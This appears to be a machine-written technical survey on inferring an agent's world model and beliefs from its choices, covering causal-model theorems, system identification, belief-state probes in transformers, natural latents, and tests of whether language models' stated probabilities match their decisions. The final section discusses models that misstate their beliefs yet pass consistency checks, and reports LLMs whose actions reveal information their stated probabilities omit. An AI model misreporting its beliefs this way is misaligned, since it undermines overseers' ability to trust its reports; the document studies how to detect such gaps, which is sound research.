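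### A theorem about robust agents

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under four main conditions, switch points can recover an entire causal model.

- The observer knows the agent's utility as a function of its decision and the variables in its environment.
- The decision doesn't change any of the variables that affect this utility. A guess about someone's sleep meets this condition, but a move in a maze doesn't, because it changes where the agent is next.
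- No single way of deciding is best in every possible environment. If one were, the agent could follow it without knowing anything about its surroundings.
- The agent's regret is at most δ under every *local intervention* and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing it, shifting it or flipping it. Hiding information from the agent also counts.

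If δ is zero, the agent's choices under all these interventions identify the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects its utility directly or indirectly, even those the agent never sees. The proof fixes every variable except one and uses switch points to find that variable's probabilities. If changing the value of a fixed variable changes these probabilities, there is an arrow between the two variables. The proof starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works backwards.

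The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average, so no choice depends on it. The recovered model determines the effects of every intervention but not the agent's counterfactual beliefs, including the beliefs about harm in the medical example.

If δ is above zero, the observer recovers an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. Suppose the agent in the treatment example believes, correctly, that a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The difference between the treatments' cure rates is 0.8α − 0.2. If the agent's regret can be as large as 0.04, it may pick either treatment whenever α is between 0.2 and 0.3. A switch at 0.2 would suggest that a is 4 times b, and a switch at 0.3 that it is only 2.3 times b. Repeating the experiment wouldn't remove this uncertainty.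 For the same reason, the recovered diagram may be missing arrows for weak effects.

Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to decisions that change the environment (technically, "mediation"), because the condition that excludes them mainly simplifies the proof. Kori and Russo cite a later paper that, according to its title, reports the result "even under mediation".

### Changing the goal instead of the environment

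Many agents make a series of decisions, and an observer often can't intervene on everything around them. Giving them new goals may be easier. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can see which of finitely many states it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its *depth* is the length of the longest list. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

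Suppose a traveller tries to cross a bridge, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the traveller can always come back and try again. The observer asks for 20 attempts and lets the traveller choose, by its first action, whether its goal is for at most r of them to succeed or for more than r to succeed. If the traveller thinks p is 80%, it gives "more than 15" a probability of 63% and "more than 16" a probability of 41%, so as r increases, it switches to "at most r" when r reaches 16. Only estimates of p between about 77% and 82% produce a switch at that point. With 200 attempts, the range is half a percentage point wide. The observer varies r much as the other experimenter varied α, but without changing the bridge.

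For an agent that sometimes fails, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The error therefore falls as one over the square root of the depth, even for an agent that usually fails. If p is 0.8 and the agent achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error in the estimate of p is at most 0.18 with goals of depth 101 and at most 0.018 with goals of depth 10,001. For a perfect agent, the error falls faster, as one over the depth.

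Richens and colleagues show why depth matters. They prove that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its first action, its policy puts no limits on any transition probability. This is because in a world where every action has the same effects, any first action is optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects, so the agent's choices can't rule out any probabilities.

Testing an agent on different goals also reveals less about causes than testing it under interventions. Goal tests can identify how likely each next state is after each action, but not which of two things that change in the same step causes the other. If exercise and sleep were both part of the next state, E and S could pursue every goal equally well. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to know more to adapt to new environments than to new goals.

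They tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

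The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the error still falls as one over the square root of depth, but the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives achieves at least half the best possible success rate whatever the probabilities are, so its choices would reveal nothing about them.

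Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals work better. The observer can ask the traveller to choose between two outcomes, such as one failed crossing or m successful crossings in a row. A traveller who thinks p is 0.8 prefers seven successes (21% likely) to one failure (20%), but prefers one failure to eight successes (17%). These two choices place p between about 79.7% and 81.2%. In general, this method has an error of order log n / n, at least for agents that don't randomise.

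Surprisingly, the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. An agent that moves at random will eventually pass through all of them, and may achieve its goal without knowing it. To do well, it only has to commit at the start to the more likely alternative, which requires knowing the probabilities. Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if the agent were penalized for taking longer. It does fail in general if the goals refer only to what the agent can see. When everything looks the same, such an agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities, so its policy doesn't reveal them.

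### Reading the agent's values

An observer with more access to the agent may need fewer goals. Many agents compute a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward they expect after taking it. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) ask when an observer can work out the transition probabilities from the Q-values. An action's Q-value is an average of what the possible next states are worth to the agent, weighted by their transition probabilities. If the observer knows the rewards, the policy and the Q-values, the only unknowns are those probabilities.

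Suppose an action can lead home, to the market or to town, which are worth 0, 5 and 10 under the agent's current goal, and the action's Q-value is 5. If outcomes are deterministic, the action must lead to the market. If they can be random, it could also lead home half the time and to town half the time. The action's Q-value under a second goal, where only the market is worth anything, would distinguish these two possibilities.

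Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite, deterministic environment, one goal is enough to reveal the agent's model, provided every state has a different value under that goal. An ordinary maze goal may not meet this condition, because squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. When outcomes are uncertain, their theorem requires at least as many goals as there are states, with rewards that vary independently across the states.

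In practice, fewer goals were often enough. In a grid of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the agent's model almost perfectly when moves were certain, four when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. Letcher and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm on four goals that concerned only its position. They recovered its model and trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies were close to optimal at reaching particular speeds, a task the original agent had never practised.

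### Agents that are good at only some things

The theorems about goals require a minimum level of performance on every goal in a large set. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents don't reach it. They prove that if a suboptimal agent never randomises and looks only at its current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails at a higher rate. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that is 95% as likely as the best one to complete each sub-goal is only about 5% as likely to complete 60 in a row. The observer therefore can't rely on deeper goals to make up for an agent's failures, because the failure rate may rise with depth.

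They instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on these goals, the bound on its error is much tighter than the earlier one. For a bridge that holds 80% of the time, a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 1%, the maximum error falls from 5.7 percentage points to 0.7. In a maze with 625 squares, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably found the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops.

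Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a goal, there is always a false model of the world under which the same behaviour would be competent. For example, a traveller might bet that at most 10 of 20 crossings will succeed, on a bridge that holds 80% of the time. This is a terrible bet, but it would be a good one if the bridge held 40% of the time. The traveller may believe that the figure is 40%, or may know the true figure and plan badly. For this reason, Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions.

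### How many choices must the observer see?

All the theorems that recover a model from choices assume that the observer knows the agent's exact policy. In practice the observer sees a limited number of choices, and so must estimate the policy as well as identify the model. If the agent always switches at exactly the same α, ten choices are enough to find that point to within 0.001, because each choice can halve the remaining range. But if the agent sometimes errs, a single mistaken choice can make the search discard the half that contains the point.

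Richens and Everitt's algorithm instead draws the mixing probability at random many times and counts how often the agent makes each choice. After 100 draws, the estimate of a switch point at 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.04. Within one standard error, a could be from 2.4 to 3.8 times b. The errors can also accumulate, because the algorithm uses each probability it estimates to calculate the next.

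Nobody has worked out how many choices the whole procedure needs, and *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem. The problem is to find how many experiments would determine the diagram and all its probabilities to within a given margin, and how that number depends on δ, when each experiment shows only one action sampled from the agent's policy. The paper suggests starting with diagrams of two variables, like those of E and S, because their identified set can be computed exactly.

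### Whose model does the observer recover?

The most serious objection to these results is that they seem to be about the environment and not about the agent's beliefs. The theorems about choices use the agent's success in the real environment, and this alone forces the recovered model to be close to the truth. Suppose A and B actually each cure 40% of the patients they suit, but the agent believes that a is three times b. When α is 0.3, it picks A, which cures 12% of patients, although B would cure 28%. Its regret is 0.16, so no theorem with a smaller δ applies to it. The theorems therefore allow only false beliefs that slightly reduce the agent's success, while an observer worried about an agent probably wants to find the ones that greatly reduce it.

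Checking that an agent meets the conditions is also hard, because the observer would have to know how well the best decision does under every intervention. But by Richens and Everitt's theorem, anyone who knows the best decisions under every intervention can already work out the causal model. Lu and colleagues' filter has a similar limitation, because it needs the true probability of a transition, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether to certify the agent's probability.

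The agent also need not store the recovered model, just as the machine with one fixed rule about the bridge stored no probabilities. Richens and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan or knows what is in it.

They handle false beliefs by changing the assumption so that the agent must do well according to its own model rather than in the real environment. Its chance of success, calculated with that model, must be at least 1 − δ times the best that the model allows. The same algorithm then recovers the agent's model, whether or not it is true, with the same error bound. The treatment example already worked this way, since the calculation that gave a = 3b never used the real cure rates. Letcher and colleagues interpret their results similarly, describing a model that fits the agent's Q-values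 as one possible subjective belief. The new assumption is weaker than Savage's because it concerns only the agent's top choice for each goal and allows for some bad planning, whereas Savage needed a consistent ranking of every act.

I think this reply works, but it means the observer has to make assumptions about the agent that success in the world can't confirm.

Inferring an agent's model from its answers requires assuming that the agent uses a single model for all of them and that it believes what the observer tells it about each intervention. If the observer announces that α is 0.25 but the agent suspects it is 0.4, a switch at that point means that 0.4a = 0.6b, so a is only 1.5 times b.

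These assumptions still have testable consequences. No model makes it sensible to aim for more than 20 successes in 20 attempts, so an agent that does so isn't following any model. The treatment example also has three switch points but only two unknown cure rates. If the comparisons with the third treatment give a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, an agent that values all cures equally must switch between A and B at α = 0.25. If it switches at 0.5 instead, at least one assumption is false. But the observer can't tell from these choices whether the agent's beliefs change from one question to the next, its goal differs from the one assumed, or it doubts what it was told about α.

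## How much of an internal state can inputs and outputs determine?

We can recover a model of the world from an agent's choices without learning how the agent stores that model, or whether it stores one at all. Engineers have a similar problem when a machine's internal state is hidden. They feed the machine inputs, record its outputs and try to work out what happens in between, which they call *system identification*. We can treat an agent as such a machine, with its observations as inputs, its actions as outputs, and whatever it retains from the past as its *state*.

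### The same behaviour in different units

Suppose a traveller has a level of worry x about a bridge. Half of the worry remains the next day, and each centimetre of rain adds b to it. The traveller hesitates for y minutes before crossing, at c minutes per unit of worry. If u is the rainfall and x′ is the next day's worry,

x′ = 0.5x + bu and y = cx.

With b = 2 and c = 3, a centimetre of rain gives a calm traveller a worry of 2. The traveller hesitates for 6 minutes, then 3 the next day and 1.5 the day after that. With b = 1 and c = 6, the worry is only 1, but the traveller hesitates for just as long. Because b and c affect the output only through their product, no pattern of rain can distinguish the two cases. An observer who could set the worry to 1 would see 3 minutes of hesitation in the first case and 6 in the second. Reading the worry directly would also distinguish them, but only if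 the observer had a scale for worry that didn't depend on rain or hesitation.

The same ambiguity exists when x is a list of hidden numbers and the model is x′ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx, where A, B and C are matrices. If S is any invertible matrix, we can describe the state as z = Sx instead. The machine with matrices SAS⁻¹, SB and CS⁻¹ responds to every input exactly as the original does, because each S⁻¹ cancels an S. Engineers call this change of coordinates a *similarity transformation*. It can combine the hidden numbers as well as change their units. For example, if one traveller has separate worries about floods and rotten timber, another could store the sum and the difference of those worries and behave identically.

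With n hidden numbers, one input and one output, the three matrices have n² + 2n entries, but the outputs depend on only 2n combinations of them. For ten hidden numbers, that is 20 combinations of 120 entries. Inputs and outputs can still determine some internal facts, such as how quickly the effect of past inputs fades. Changing coordinates doesn't alter that rate, so every equivalent description of the first traveller has the same 0.5.

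Such differences are often harmless. Kori and Russo give the example of two world models that store a red block and a blue block in opposite slots. If we also swap the labels on the actions that move the blocks, the models make the same predictions and decisions, so it makes little sense to ask which one is right.

### States that never show

A model is *minimal* if no model with fewer hidden numbers gives the same outputs. Any two minimal linear models with the same behaviour differ only by a similarity transformation, but a real machine may contain more than the minimum. A part of the state is *unobservable* if no output ever depends on it, and *uncontrollable* if no input can change it. For example, if the traveller also counts storms, and the count never affects the worry or the hesitation, the count is unobservable. Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical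 Systems* that the inputs and outputs of a linear system determine only the part that is both completely observable and completely controllable.

The part of the state that inputs and outputs don't determine can still matter. In *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, Gilbert (1963) complained that engineers had published inaccurate stability analyses because they had not accounted for every way a system could respond. For example, a hidden quantity that grows by 10% a day will be 117 times as large after 50 days, even if every output stays steady. Similarly, an agent could have a belief that affects none of its actions now but would affect them if someone modified the agent.

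### Inputs have to vary

In 1970, Richard Bellman and Karl Johan Åström introduced *structural identifiability*. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect experiments could determine its value, given the model's form. The first traveller's b and c are not identifiable, but b becomes identifiable if the observer already knows that c is 3.

Even when a model passes, the observer may not have given it sufficiently varied inputs. Suppose the observer can measure the worry itself, now called y, and

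y′ = ay + bu.

If a centimetre of rain falls every day, the worry eventually settles at b/(1 − a). It settles at 2 both for a traveller with a = 0.5 and b = 1, who reacts strongly to rain but forgets quickly, and for one with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, who reacts less but forgets more slowly.

| Days since the rain began | Worry if a = 0.5, b = 1 | Worry if a = 0.8, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
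| 2 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.976 |
| Eventually | 2 | 2 |

An observer who sees the rain begin can tell the travellers apart on the first day, but one who arrives after the worry has settled can't, however long the rain lasts (ignoring random disturbances).

Identifying a more complicated machine takes more varied inputs. If the input rises and falls in a single regular rhythm, we can learn at most two numbers from the response, its size and its delay. That is enough to find a and b, but finding the 20 combinations in the earlier example would take at least ten rhythms. Engineers call an input that varies enough for this *persistently exciting*.

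Variety can also reduce ambiguity about hidden concepts. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) consider images generated from hidden concepts and labelled only by class, such as "shark" or "turtle". They prove that if the classes differ enough in the concepts they involve, any model that fits the data and satisfies certain technical conditions must separate the same class-related concepts. The models can still differ in the order of the concepts and the scale of each one, but they can't mix two concepts. When only some classes differ enough, the models must still separate the concepts unique to those classes.

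### Feedback hides parameters

An input can change every day and still reveal too little if it responds to the output. Suppose u is now news from a friend, positive if it is alarming and negative if it is reassuring. Each day the friend offers reassurance equal to the traveller's worry, so u = −y. The equation becomes

y′ = (a − b)y.

The observer can learn a − b, but not a or b individually. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the worry halves every day. It also halves every day if a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, although the worry would then fade faster on its own and the friend would have less influence.

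Any of three changes in the friend's behavior would separate the two cases. If the friend stops talking, the share of worry that remains each day is a, which is 0.9 or 0.8. If the friend gives twice as much reassurance, the share is a − 2b, which is 0.1 or 0.2. The friend could also add a random amount v to the news each day, and the effect of v on the next day's worry would be b. This is like the effect of rainfall in the demand curve example, which moved the price for reasons unrelated to demand.

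An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so recordings of agents at work often contain feedback. If a user always corrects an assistant in the same way, for example, the record may not show how much of the assistant's improvement came from the corrections. An observer can find out by varying the corrections independently of the assistant's mistakes.

### Hidden states that change at random

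A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a machine with a finite number of states. At each step it produces a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

David Blackwell and Lambert Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, studied a machine with four states that outputs 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two. They proved that, outside certain exceptional cases, the probabilities of eight sequences of at most four symbols determine the probability of every sequence. The machine has 12 independent transition probabilities, so there are at least four independent ways to change them without changing the probability of any output sequence.

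Suppose a lamp flashes red or green, and each flash repeats the previous colour 65% of the time. One explanation is that the lamp stores its last colour and repeats it with 65% probability. Another is that it has a red mode and a green mode, each of which produces its own colour 80% of the time, and that after each flash it has a 75% chance of entering the mode that matches the colour it just showed. Under the second explanation, the chance of a repeat is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, so the two explanations are observationally equivalent.

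An observer who has just seen red is certain of the hidden state under the first explanation, because the state is "last colour red". Under the second, the observer gives a red mood a probability of only 75%. Doubling the probability of a red mood and subtracting a half gives the probability of "last colour red". Hayashi (2018), in *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model*, gives the general rule, which he credits to Ito, Amari and Kobayashi. Two HMMs produce the same outputs exactly when an invertible linear map converts one into the other, after we remove the parts that don't affect the outputs. This map is the counterpart of the similarity transformation. Hayashi adds that an observer can test whether two HMMs are equivalent by comparing the probabilities of sequences only up to a certain finite length.

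Restricting the class of HMMs can remove nearly all of this freedom. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) considers HMMs in which each output depends only on the current state and doesn't affect the next one. It proves that, under certain conditions, the distribution of three consecutive outputs identifies everything except the names of the states. *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015) lists the main conditions, which include that the transition matrix is invertible and that no state's output distribution is a combination of the others'. Blackwell and Koopmans's machine fails the second condition because it has four states but only two outputs. The lamp with moods is outside the class because the colour it shows affects its next mood.

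### Belief states

Now consider an agent that knows the right HMM and has to predict its outputs. The *belief state* is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything the agent has seen. Write it as a row of numbers η. For each symbol x, let T(x) be the matrix whose entries give the probability of starting in one state, showing x and ending up in another. When x appears, the belief state becomes

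η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

For the lamp with moods, the agent starts at (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying by T(red) gives (0.375, 0.125), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.75, 0.25).

A belief state can contain more than a prediction of the next symbol. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine that repeats a cycle of three steps: a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 0 then 1 knows that the next digit is random. Someone who sees 1 then 0 thinks the machine is equally likely to produce its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. Both give the next digit an even chance of being 0. But the first person is certain that the digit after that will be 0, while the second gives this a probability of only 25%. A predictor that treated these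 two histories as the same would make worse predictions one step later.

### Do neural networks have belief states?

Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by hidden Markov models (HMMs) with three to five hidden states. The networks received only the symbols as input. The researchers then looked for a *linear probe*, a fixed weighted sum of the network's internal activations that would give the correct belief state for every input.

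For an HMM called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The probe found nearly the same pattern in a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional activations. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input. In a second HMM, which produces two random digits and then a third that shows whether they differed, many belief states predict the same next symbol. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). This information was spread across the network's layers, with no single layer containing all of it.

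A network's outputs don't determine whether it represents beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the second task perfectly but doesn't represent the belief state linearly. Only examining its internals would distinguish it from a perfectly trained network. Researchers therefore had to discover by experiment that training tends to produce linear representations.

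The probe also can't determine which of several equivalent HMMs a network's beliefs are about. If a weighted sum of activations gives the probability that the lamp's last colour was red, another weighted sum gives the probability that the lamp is in a red mood. The two probes fit equally well. They show that the network distinguishes between histories that lead to different predictions, but not that it represents the lamp as having either a memory or moods.

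Shai and colleagues expected networks to represent the belief states of a minimal model. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) tested this on sequences that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. One of these sequences has a compact description in the mathematics of a single quantum bit, and another needs a theory more general than quantum theory. The transformers and recurrent networks tested ran on ordinary computers, but their activations matched the compact descriptions much better than they matched approximations that used only the last three symbols. So a network's "belief state" can be a list of numbers that summarises what the past implies about the future, without being a probability distribution over hidden states of any kind. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures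 in transformer representations* (2025) relates the geometry of belief states to attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from earlier symbols.

More recent work has moved from small networks to language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs. They designed 30 of these HMMs themselves, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each model had to work out the HMM from the sequence and keep track of its hidden state. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM.

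In Mess3, each belief state corresponds to a different next-letter prediction, and a linear map converts one into the other, so a linear probe cannot distinguish a network that represents beliefs from one that represents only predictions. In two other families of HMM, Balcells and colleagues found that activations predicted the belief state better than next-letter probabilities did, by roughly the margin the theory implied. But probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter was independent of the rest, so a high R² alone is weak evidence that a network represents beliefs. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on text with a hidden topic that moved around a ring of eight states. A probe could read the belief state, but information about how one state leads to the next seems to have added only about 0.08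 to its R².

Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations to encode a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied, and inserting an unrelated belief didn't have this effect. The representation therefore seems to affect the predictions. But every belief state includes a next-letter prediction, and changing that part alone might explain the result. When the researchers changed the belief while keeping the next-letter prediction fixed, they could detect the change in later layers, but they don't know whether it affected predictions of letters further ahead. These experiments at least had a correct belief state to compare with, which is usually missing when researchers probe whether a language model thinks a sentence is true.

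### Must equivalent models share concepts?

Two agents can agree in all their predictions and still explain them with different hidden variables. *Math for AI safety* asks whether those variables must be translatable into one another, or whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that ours can't express. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee a translation. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each has a hidden variable that accounts for any connection between the observations. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

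- *Mediation*: given the variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

If Alice's variable meets both conditions, Bob's variable always determines it. X₁ and X₂ both contain the value of Alice's variable, and Bob's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so Bob's variable must contain that value too.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that nothing weaker would guarantee a translation. Suppose two scouts report whether a bridge is safe, and their reports agree 68% of the time. Alice thinks the bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that each scout is independently right 80% of the time, so the probability that their reports agree is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Bob thinks the second scout repeats the first scout's report 68% of the time. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every pair of reports. But Bob's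 hidden variable is the first report, which doesn't determine the bridge's condition, since Alice still gives the bridge a 20% chance of being unsafe if that report is "safe". Her hidden variable, the bridge's condition, satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because one report isn't enough to determine it.

No other choice of variable would have helped Alice, because these two reports have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if we can work out some fact with certainty from either observation alone, and the observations are independent once we know that fact. Without a natural latent, Bob may still use a variable that translates into Alice's, but she has no guarantee that he will.

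More reports can make Alice's variable approximately natural. Suppose X₁ is a set of 25 independent reports and X₂ is another 25. If each report is right 80% of the time, the majority in either set is wrong only about once in 2,700 cases. Any variable Bob uses to explain why the two majorities nearly always agree must come close to determining what Alice calls the condition of the bridge. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for approximations like this. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Either set nearly always reveals which side is more likely. The theorem implies that any variable that makes the two sets independent leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first set, compared with one bit for the toss of a fair coin.

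Wentworth and Lorell also expect learning systems to represent natural latents without being required to. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain how the observations are related, so a system with limited capacity would have a reason to store it and discard the rest. This argument is informal and not part of the theorem. They add that agents would still have to discover which of their words or variables correspond.

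Even a perfect translation can change what a variable refers to. Suppose Bob thinks the 50 people who reported on the bridge judged it by its paint, and that 80% of them call a freshly painted bridge safe and a shabby one unsafe. Alice's "safe" then translates into Bob's "freshly painted", and they agree about the probability of every set of reports. They disagree about what an engineer would find by testing the timbers, but the reports don't include such a test.

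## Can a language model's stated probabilities be tested against its decisions?

A language model will give a probability that a patient has heart disease, but the number may have little to do with how the model would diagnose that patient. Scoring rules are little help, because they depend on rewards, and it is hard to know what would work as a reward for a language model or to provide it. But a researcher can present the same patient to the same model many times, each time in a fresh conversation, which isn't possible with a person. If the researcher asks for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, the stated probability can't influence the decision. The researcher can also count how often the model takes each action.

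*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Khurram Yamin and colleagues, uses these counts to test whether a nearly rational agent could hold the model's stated probability and still act as the model does. The researchers don't assume a particular utility function, so they reject a stated probability only if no utility function could reconcile it with the model's actions.

### Which agents count as nearly rational?

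The paper's agent chooses how often to take each action, so as to maximise its expected utility minus a penalty C that depends only on those frequencies. If C is zero, it always takes the best action. Other penalties make it choose randomly, in the way economists assume in dynamic discrete choice models, or make it reluctant to depart from a default policy.

The agent's utility can depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the patient's record. Without this restriction, some utility function would fit any behaviour, and the agent would need no beliefs about illness. Any policy, for example, fits an agent that gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does. The researchers therefore treat anything in the model's decisions that predicts illness as part of its belief.

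This convention can misclassify a value as a belief. Suppose a model believes and reports that a child and an adult each have a 30% chance of being ill, but diagnoses only the child because it puts more weight on avoiding missed illnesses in children. If 40% of the children given this estimate and 20% of the adults are ill, the model's decisions predict illness better than its stated probabilities do. The researchers would conclude that the model had information it hadn't reported.

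### Does the action reveal more than the number?

If the stated probability is the agent's real belief, it should reflect everything the agent knows about whether the patient is ill. Once we know that probability, also knowing the agent's action should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. This condition is called *belief sufficiency*.

For example, suppose a model states 30% for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 40 of them as ill.

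| Result | Among the 40 diagnosed | Among the 60 not diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 12 are ill (30%) | 18 are ill (30%) |
| Fails | 24 are ill (60%) | 6 are ill (10%) |

In both rows, 30 of the 100 patients are ill, so the stated probability of 30% is perfectly calibrated. But in the second row, the model's decisions separate the ill from the healthy much better than its stated probabilities do. A badly calibrated model can still pass the test. If half the patients in each group were ill, the stated 30% would be wrong, but the decisions would give no further information about who is ill.

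Sufficiency also holds for agents that exaggerate small probabilities or dislike losses more than they like gains, as long as their choices depend on the patient only through their belief. But a model that stated random numbers and acted at random would also satisfy sufficiency, so the test needs a second condition.

### Do choices move with the number?

As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that do relatively better when the patient is ill. With only two actions, it should diagnose illness more often. With a third option, such as deferring the decision, the expected pattern is less obvious, because deferral might become more common and then less common as the probability rises.

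The general condition is *cyclic monotonicity*. At each of several beliefs, an agent has a set of frequencies with which it chooses each action. The condition holds if no reassignment of these sets among the beliefs would raise the agent's total expected utility. A reassignment leaves the total penalty unchanged because the same sets are still in use, so if it raised total expected utility, the agent would have done better to choose that way in the first place.

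The condition is simpler when there are only two states, ill and healthy. Let d be an action's utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. The average d of the agent's choices must never fall as the probability of illness rises. In the example below, d is 1 for diagnosing illness, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling illness out.

| Stated probability | Diagnose | Defer | Rule out | Average d |
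|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |

The model passes, even though it defers most often in the middle. The researchers don't know d, so they search for the values between 0 and 1 that make the smallest increase as large as possible. Here the best value for deferring is about 0.57, which makes both increases about 0.27.

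A model with only two actions would fail if it diagnosed illness in 20% of patients when it stated a 10% probability of illness, in 70% when it stated 40%, and in 40% when it stated 80%. The rate of diagnosis rises and then falls, so one of these changes makes the model less likely to choose the action that does better when the patient is ill, whichever action that is, even though the stated probability of illness has increased.

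### What does passing both tests show?

The researchers prove that the data meet both conditions if and only if some agent that really holds each stated probability could produce the same joint distribution of stated probabilities, actions and true diagnoses. (Here C can be any convex penalty, including zero.) This agent takes each action as often as the model did at that stated probability. Monotonicity guarantees that some utility function and penalty make those frequencies optimal, and the sufficiency condition guarantees that the actions have the right relationship with the true diagnoses. If the data meet both conditions, no other test of the same three quantities could refute the model's report.

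An observer who also uses the patients' records could check whether patients with the same stated probability receive each diagnosis equally often. They should under the paper's main definition, which gives the agent a single best set of diagnosis frequencies for each belief. A model would fail this test if it stated the same probability for patients at two hospitals but diagnosed illness in a larger share of them at one. It could still pass the paper's tests if illness were equally common at both hospitals.

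Passing both tests shows only that the data haven't refuted the report. Suppose a model always states half the probability it believes, and diagnoses illness whenever it believes the chance is at least 20%. That is the right threshold if missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. The model therefore diagnoses illness whenever it states at least 10%. An honest model would do the same if missing an illness were nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the two models are observationally equivalent, like the real wife and the rescaled wife.

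A model could pass the tests even if it stated 10% when it believed 90% and 90% when it believed 10%, because some utility function rewards diagnosing healthy people as ill. An observer who assumes that the model prefers correct diagnoses can rule this out, but still can't rule out a model that states half the probability it believes.

### Results for models from 2025

The researchers tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. Two tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probabilistic models of fever and infant crying that a pediatric specialist had built. Each task had 200 cases, each repeated five times. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

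All 16 model-task pairs failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers trained one algorithm to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and another to predict it from the stated probability and the action. Adding the action reduced the mean squared error by an average of 5% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 at high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama.

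The reductions vary widely between tasks, so a small average reduction is a poor guide to whether we can trust a model's stated probabilities on a new task. For DeepSeek, the reduction was 22% on heart disease but close to zero or negative on the other three tasks. Heart disease was difficult for every model, with reductions from 10% to 22%.

Recalibrating the stated probabilities to match the actual frequencies didn't help. It increased the estimated dependence between action and truth in 15 of the 16 pairings.

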